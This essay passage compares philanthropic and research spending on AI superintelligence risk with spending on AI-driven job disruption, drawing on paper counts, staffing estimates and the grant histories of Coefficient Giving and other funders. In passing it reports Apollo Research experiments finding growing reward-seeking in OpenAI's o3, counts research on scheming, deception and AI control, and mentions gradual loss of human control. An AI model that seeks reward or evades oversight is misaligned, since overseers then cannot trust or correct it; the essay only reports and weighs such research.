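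Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that the early arrival of dangerous AI deserves more attention than its probability alone would justify. If it comes soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so each extra year of work adds more. He asked colleagues to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Their median estimates were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so on these estimates the next unit of work would do about three times as much good if it prepared for early rather than late AI.

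In a second version, where present work attracts more work later, preparing for late AI came out about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates came from five to eight people and varied widely, so neither result is firm. But both versions treat *S* as changing over time. When a project's main value is its direct contribution to a solution, the relevant *S* is everything anyone will spend before the solution is needed, including money that hasn't yet arrived.

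This could change the answer in the invented example, where spending stood at $10 million on superintelligence risk and $1 million on economic disruption. Suppose that rising unemployment alarms legislators, and they increase funding for research into economic disruption early enough for it to be useful. Total spending on that research reaches $100 million, while spending on superintelligence risk reaches only $50 million. The marginal values are then in the ratio 5/50 to 1/100, so a dollar does ten times as much good on superintelligence risk. A late surge in funding is plausible because voters notice unemployment. But money that comes after the damage doesn't count, nor does money spent on benefits without studying whether they work.

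### What a superintelligence could do for us

Some work may be better left until AI can do it, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery greatly, for example, there is limited value in paying people to search for new drugs by hand. But the paper rejects the view that alignment is the only problem to prepare for. Many people who expect superintelligence hold this view because they think that if alignment fails, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, an aligned superintelligence can solve the other problems.

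They think preparation for a problem should start now if the problem will arrive, or the chance to solve it will disappear, before a superintelligence can help. The chance can disappear because early rules tend to last. For example, the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. New institutions also take years to negotiate, even with very clever advisers.

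Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will control superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, so both could gain by promising now to share. Once one of them controls a superintelligence, it has no reason to make that promise.

By these criteria, only part of the economic problem can wait. Entry-level hiring has already fallen, before any superintelligence exists, and no future adviser can give a 2026 graduate back the years spent without a first job. Governments that want to help these people have to use existing methods. Measurement can't wait either. Officials can ask firms today which employees use AI, but nobody will be able to reconstruct the answers reliably in ten years.

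It makes more sense to delay the detailed design of taxes and benefits for a world without paid work, because an aligned superintelligence could probably compare thousands of schemes in the time a commission takes to compare three. The work still has some value now, because wages could collapse before such help exists if machines learn to do most jobs without becoming superintelligent.

Ownership is different, because by the time a superintelligence could give excellent advice on sharing wealth, the people who hold that wealth might no longer want to share it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to create enormous wealth but warn that it could end up with only a few people. As long as most people don't know whether they will be among the owners, they have reason to support a rule that gives everyone a stake. Once the future owners know who they are, they will have less reason to agree and more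 power to refuse. On this reasoning, a funder worried about near-complete automation should pay for work on ownership and taxing rights before work on the details of a basic income.

Alignment can't be left to an aligned superintelligence, since somebody has to align it first. Anyone who leaves part of the economic problem for that superintelligence to solve is therefore relying on alignment to succeed.

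## What researchers work on and what funders pay for

To compare how much good additional funding would do for each problem, a funder needs to know how much already goes to each. No complete account exists for either. People have counted papers, researchers and grants, but their totals vary greatly depending on what they include.

### Papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. Based on titles and abstracts, the model labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

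| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers outside the established safety organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, although the method misses some links.

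*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project, estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, compared with 215 in the conference count for 2019 to 2023. ETO searched a far larger collection of articles and used a very broad definition of safety, while the conference count puts truthfulness, reliability and fairness in separate categories. The two results are much closer as shares of AI research, at about 2% for ETO and 1% for the conferences. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* finds that about 10% of AI research in English has a medical application.

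ETO had to write its own definition of safety research because the field has no widely accepted one. A definition narrower than either of these would leave very few papers. The conference count includes 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned). However, safety researchers publish much of their work outside conferences, in reports and blog posts such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

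Economists usually circulate their results as working papers first. RePEc, an index of economics research, regularly lists new ones about AI in *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It listed 15 papers on 15 June and 16 more a week later, including one on how generative AI reorganises demand for labour and another on whether people prefer AI that can explain itself. The 29 June list had 22 papers, including a comparison of how algorithms and people play the prisoner's dilemma.

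At that rate, the list would include about 900 papers a year, but many have nothing to do with jobs. The similarity between that number and the 999 safety papers in 2026 is a coincidence. The conferences reject 70 to 80% of submissions, while working papers are often drafts that no journal has reviewed.

Some economics papers also count as research on superintelligence risk. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* cites a 2015 result by Carroll, which shows that a simple linear contract is best when an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do. The proof assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, but an AI agent might. The UK AI Security Institute has asked economists what arrangement would be best for such an agent. The essay suggests that models of this kind may be hard to publish because economists like to study trade-offs, and extinction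 is an extreme outcome. If so, published papers understate how much economists could contribute to alignment.

### People

AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers doubled to about 600, while the number of people working on policy, governance and advocacy increased fivefold to about 500.

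These figures are rough, too low for some groups and too high for others. They include ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which has about 18 working on technical safety, and 25 at a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter of the work concerns advanced AI. They may also omit university researchers who spend half the week on alignment.

Economists who study AI and jobs are even harder to count, because most belong to a broader field and move between topics. Someone who uses payroll data to study AI this year may have used it to study the minimum wage last year. The economic problem is therefore less neglected than a count of current specialists would suggest. If unemployment rose sharply, many trained economists could start studying it within months, using methods they already know. Fewer people could move into alignment that quickly, though the growing number of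 conference papers from outsiders suggests that machine-learning researchers are making the move.

### How Open Philanthropy chose

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has published its reasoning for more than ten years, so outsiders can see how it chose between the two problems.

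Coefficient Giving's staff began with what they called a shallow investigation of AI because the stakes seemed high and few philanthropists were interested, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015). At the time, the two best-known institutes working on risks from advanced AI each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The staff wanted to know why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to the arguments about these risks. They took the risks more seriously after leading researchers signed an open letter on AI in 2015, though they weren't sure that all the signatories were worried about losing control of AI.

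The write-up mentions "technological disemployment" only in a list of concerns that the staff had not examined closely. Open Philanthropy therefore didn't begin by studying and comparing both problems.

A year later, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) why the subject would become a major priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely, but likely enough to matter given the stakes. His biggest doubt had been whether early research could help, because future AI might be too different from the systems of the time. He changed his mind partly because transformative AI might arrive soon enough for that research to apply, and partly because researchers he talked to had persuaded him that there were useful technical problems to work on.

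This time he did discuss jobs, writing that automation could increase inequality and leave many people with worse employment options. But he said Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to focus on this. He expected the change to be gradual, which would give people time to respond, and the damage to be less extreme than from misuse or accidents. He also thought the problem was somewhat less neglected. He added that all of this could easily change.

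His expectation of gradual change has held up so far. The gap in young workers' employment opened over more than three years, and governments could have acted at any time. But if machines learned to do every task within five years, as in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, governments would have little time to respond. His judgement about severity fits the disruption that has already happened, but not gradual disempowerment, which could begin with lost jobs and end in permanent loss of control. Whether jobs are still the less neglected problem depends on which spending is counted.

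### From "Potential Risks" to "Navigating Transformative AI"

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) places the AI programme within a set of grants chosen for their effect on the long-term future. It also explains that many policy proposals went unfunded because staff couldn't tell whether policies such as stricter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe more or less likely. The risk of harm can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. For example, a grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and no other effect has an expected value of 40 units, but adding a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm lowers it to 20.

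In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen still put the highest-stakes risks first. One of their main concerns was rapid change that strains institutions. This could include mass unemployment, but their example was military instability.

That October, Open Philanthropy changed its AI programme's name from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) gives two main reasons. The old name had led some people to think the organisation opposed AI or technology in general, and it left out work on making the most of AI's benefits. Staff still chose grants the same way, and the vast majority of the money still went towards preventing catastrophe. Staff argued that markets neglect this work, competition discourages companies from investing enough in safety, and governments have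 been slow to act.

The programme then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

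One reason for the hurry is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Another is that new donors may soon enter the field, and organisations need time to grow before they can use the money well. Ord's argument for starting slow work early supports this, because an organisation first funded in 2028 will lack the two years of experience it could have gained by starting in 2026.

Coefficient Giving now pays for some economic work, mostly through a separate programme. In June 2026 it invited proposals totalling $10–30 million on how transformative AI could affect health and prosperity, especially for poor people. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026) suggests projects such as a quarterly survey of jobs and incomes in outsourcing, and research on how poorer countries could raise revenue if taxes on wages shrink. These countries may lose call-centre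 and software work before they have developed other industries. Proposals mainly about catastrophic risk have to go to the other fund (Mousa, 2026).

Coefficient Giving is also paying Epoch AI $68 million over three years, partly for new programmes on the economics of AI. But even the top of the $10–30 million range is less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety and related work in 2026, and some of those projects will be about medicine. Its priorities look much the same as in 2016, although it now sets aside some money for economic disruption.

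### Funders with other priorities

The Future of Life Institute included both problems from the start. Its research priorities document of January 2015 listed short-term priorities, such as forecasting which jobs machines would take and finding policies to help the people affected, and long-term ones, such as keeping control of very capable systems. Elon Musk donated $10 million for research grants, and Open Philanthropy also contributed. That July, the institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects, most of them technical. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave the economy less weight in its own plans.

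Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, puts more weight on how AI affects people now. Its members, including the Ford and Mellon foundations, announced in October 2025 that they would spend $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. In a statement published by Omidyar Network, the MacArthur Foundation's president, John Palfrey, says the stakes are too high to leave decisions to a few companies and their leaders. His reason differs from Karnofsky's, but someone could believe that superintelligence is dangerous and also think the public should have more say over AI.

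Work is one of the coalition's five priority areas, alongside democracy, education, the arts and personal security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence* reports that members have to make grants in only one of the five, so a foundation can join without spending anything on jobs. The coalition made its first grants, worth $18 million, in May 2026. They included $500,000 each for nine organisations and $3 million for a project on AI and civic life, according to Cummings's *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet* (2026).

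Other funders support research on employment more directly. The Sloan Foundation (2025) gave Carnegie Mellon University $1,635,867 to study how firms' use of AI changes jobs and the skills they need. Schmidt Sciences funds research on both problems. Its *Advancing quantitative social science research* offers early-career economists and other social scientists up to $200,000 each for field experiments and similar studies. Worker displacement is one of the themes for 2026. Acemoglu and Autor were among the economists who helped Schmidt Sciences choose earlier projects.

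A $200,000 grant can pay for someone to analyse existing payroll records or run a small experiment in a willing company, but not for a large trial of a remedy such as basic income. The US basic income trial gave its participants almost $40 million, enough for about 200 such grants. This partly explains why economists have so much more evidence on who is losing work than on how to support people in a heavily automated economy.

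### Companies and governments

AI companies fund research on both problems, and they employ many of the people who do it. In June 2026, OpenAI opened a programme to support outside economists and invited proposals for empirical studies of AI's economic impact (*Economic Research Exchange*, 2026). It also hires academics part-time. OpenAI's *Economic Research Collaborators* lists Annie Liang of Northwestern University, who has written about how to use an AI adviser that may be misaligned. Korinek leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic and co-directs a university initiative on its economics, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026).

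The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, treats AI's economic effects as part of its work on "AI resilience" but is developing a separate programme for them because of the scale of the change. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that in June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, which also cover biological and cyber threats. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

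The British government funds alignment research mainly through the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs. The project has more than £27 million, but some of it comes from other backers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Counting the full amount as government spending would therefore overstate what taxpayers contribute.

Company funding creates a conflict of interest because an AI company may prefer studies that find few job losses, or alignment research that finds faults it can easily fix. But companies have also supported research with unwelcome results. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on the experiments that found growing reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 model. It also provided much of the funding for the basic income trial, in which recipients worked less. Company support therefore doesn't guarantee a favorable result, though these examples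 don't show how many studies companies declined to fund or publish.

### Adding up the money

Manifund, which itself makes grants for AI safety, estimates how much each major funder gives. The table uses its figures, in millions of dollars.

| Funder of AI safety | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
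| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving also depends on what is counted. Its public database lists $324 million in grants from its main AI fund, while the organisation reports $351 million for AI safety, security and building up the field. Manifund's figure of $409 million combines the main AI fund with another that covers catastrophic risks more generally.

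The equivalent total for research on AI and work is much smaller. A generous estimate includes Humanity AI's whole budget, which averages $100 million a year, all $30 million that Coefficient Giving might spend through its call for proposals, a third of Epoch AI's three-year grant, and the Sloan grant. These add up to about $155 million, one-twelfth of the total for AI safety. If Humanity AI splits its money evenly among its five areas, the estimate falls to about $75 million, one twenty-fifth of the AI safety total. Counting other donors would raise the estimate, but they would need to give well over $1 billion a year for it to match the total for AI safety.

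Philanthropists therefore now neglect the economic problem more than superintelligence risk, the reverse of what Karnofsky thought in 2016. But much economic research relies on public money. Universities pay labour economists' salaries, statistical offices collect the data, and the Federal Reserve Board and the Census Bureau have published research on AI and employment. The totals above exclude all of this spending, as well as what AI companies spend on alignment researchers.

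Far more money goes to economic disruption than to superintelligence risk if the cost of helping workers is included. The United States spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers and tens of billions on unemployment insurance. The comparison is misleading for a funder choosing between research grants, because researchers can't learn from an unemployment cheque whether AI caused the job loss or which remedy works best. But a politician dividing a national budget should count this spending.

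### Spending and progress

Spending measures how much effort a problem receives, not how large the problem is, so we can't tell from spending alone which problem is more neglected. If superintelligence risk deserves 100 times as much money as economic disruption but gets 12 times as much, it is still the more neglected problem.

Spending is a much poorer measure of maturity. The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2026, yet Bengio and colleagues still called alignment an open scientific problem this year. Some of the new papers may repeat one another or examine faults that matter only in current models. A field can also attract money because its central questions remain unanswered.

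Researchers can produce good evidence on a small budget if somebody else has already paid for the data. Humlum and Vestergaard, for example, used Danish government registers that already recorded workers' earnings and hours. The cost of their study reflects little of the decades of record-keeping behind it. Alignment researchers have no comparable public records, so they have to spend more of their money on building tests and getting access to models.

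### What a list of grants leaves out

A grant doesn't necessarily show which problem its funder thinks matters more. A foundation may be able to give only to certain causes, or may have divided its budget between departments years ago. Coefficient Giving, for example, keeps its programme on global health and wellbeing separate from its fund for catastrophic risks, so a grant for work on jobs from the first doesn't mean that anyone compared it with the best alignment grant and preferred it.

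A few donors also have a lot of influence. Moskovitz is a major funder of Coefficient Giving and is providing about $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Most of the rest comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Funds that agree about priorities may do so because they share a donor.

Donors and advisers can also have financial or personal ties to AI companies. In 2015 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and approved parts of its first write-up on AI. To limit such conflicts, the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they normally give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they don't profit from the policies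 they support.

Grants also depend on who applies and who is available to assess the proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $2–4 million for its Freedom track, one of three in its main 2026 round. It eventually recommended about $31 million, more than for either of the other tracks, so its original budget was a very poor guide to its priorities.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It closed its open call for AI governance proposals in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves, according to its *Request for Proposals*. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to start an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, staff approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.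 Fast decisions let each employee make more grants, but they leave less time to discover that a project is a bad idea.

Coefficient Giving also reports more promising safety projects than people to work on them. Yet many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some take fewer people than they have room for. Between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows are due to finish these programmes in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked at safety organisations in 2025. The field may lack experienced researchers who can lead projects, in which case more money for salaries would help only if it attracted them from elsewhere. Or recruiters may be turning away people who could do the work, and changing how programmes select people could then do more good than another large grant.

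A low total for research on jobs could mean that funders think little of the subject, or that few economists have proposed projects that need millions. The proposals that each funder narrowly rejected would show which explanation is right. If Coefficient Giving's best rejected project on employment were much stronger than its best rejected project on alignment, moving some money towards research on jobs would do more good, whatever the current totals. Foundations rarely publish their rejections, but they could describe the strongest ones without naming the applicants.
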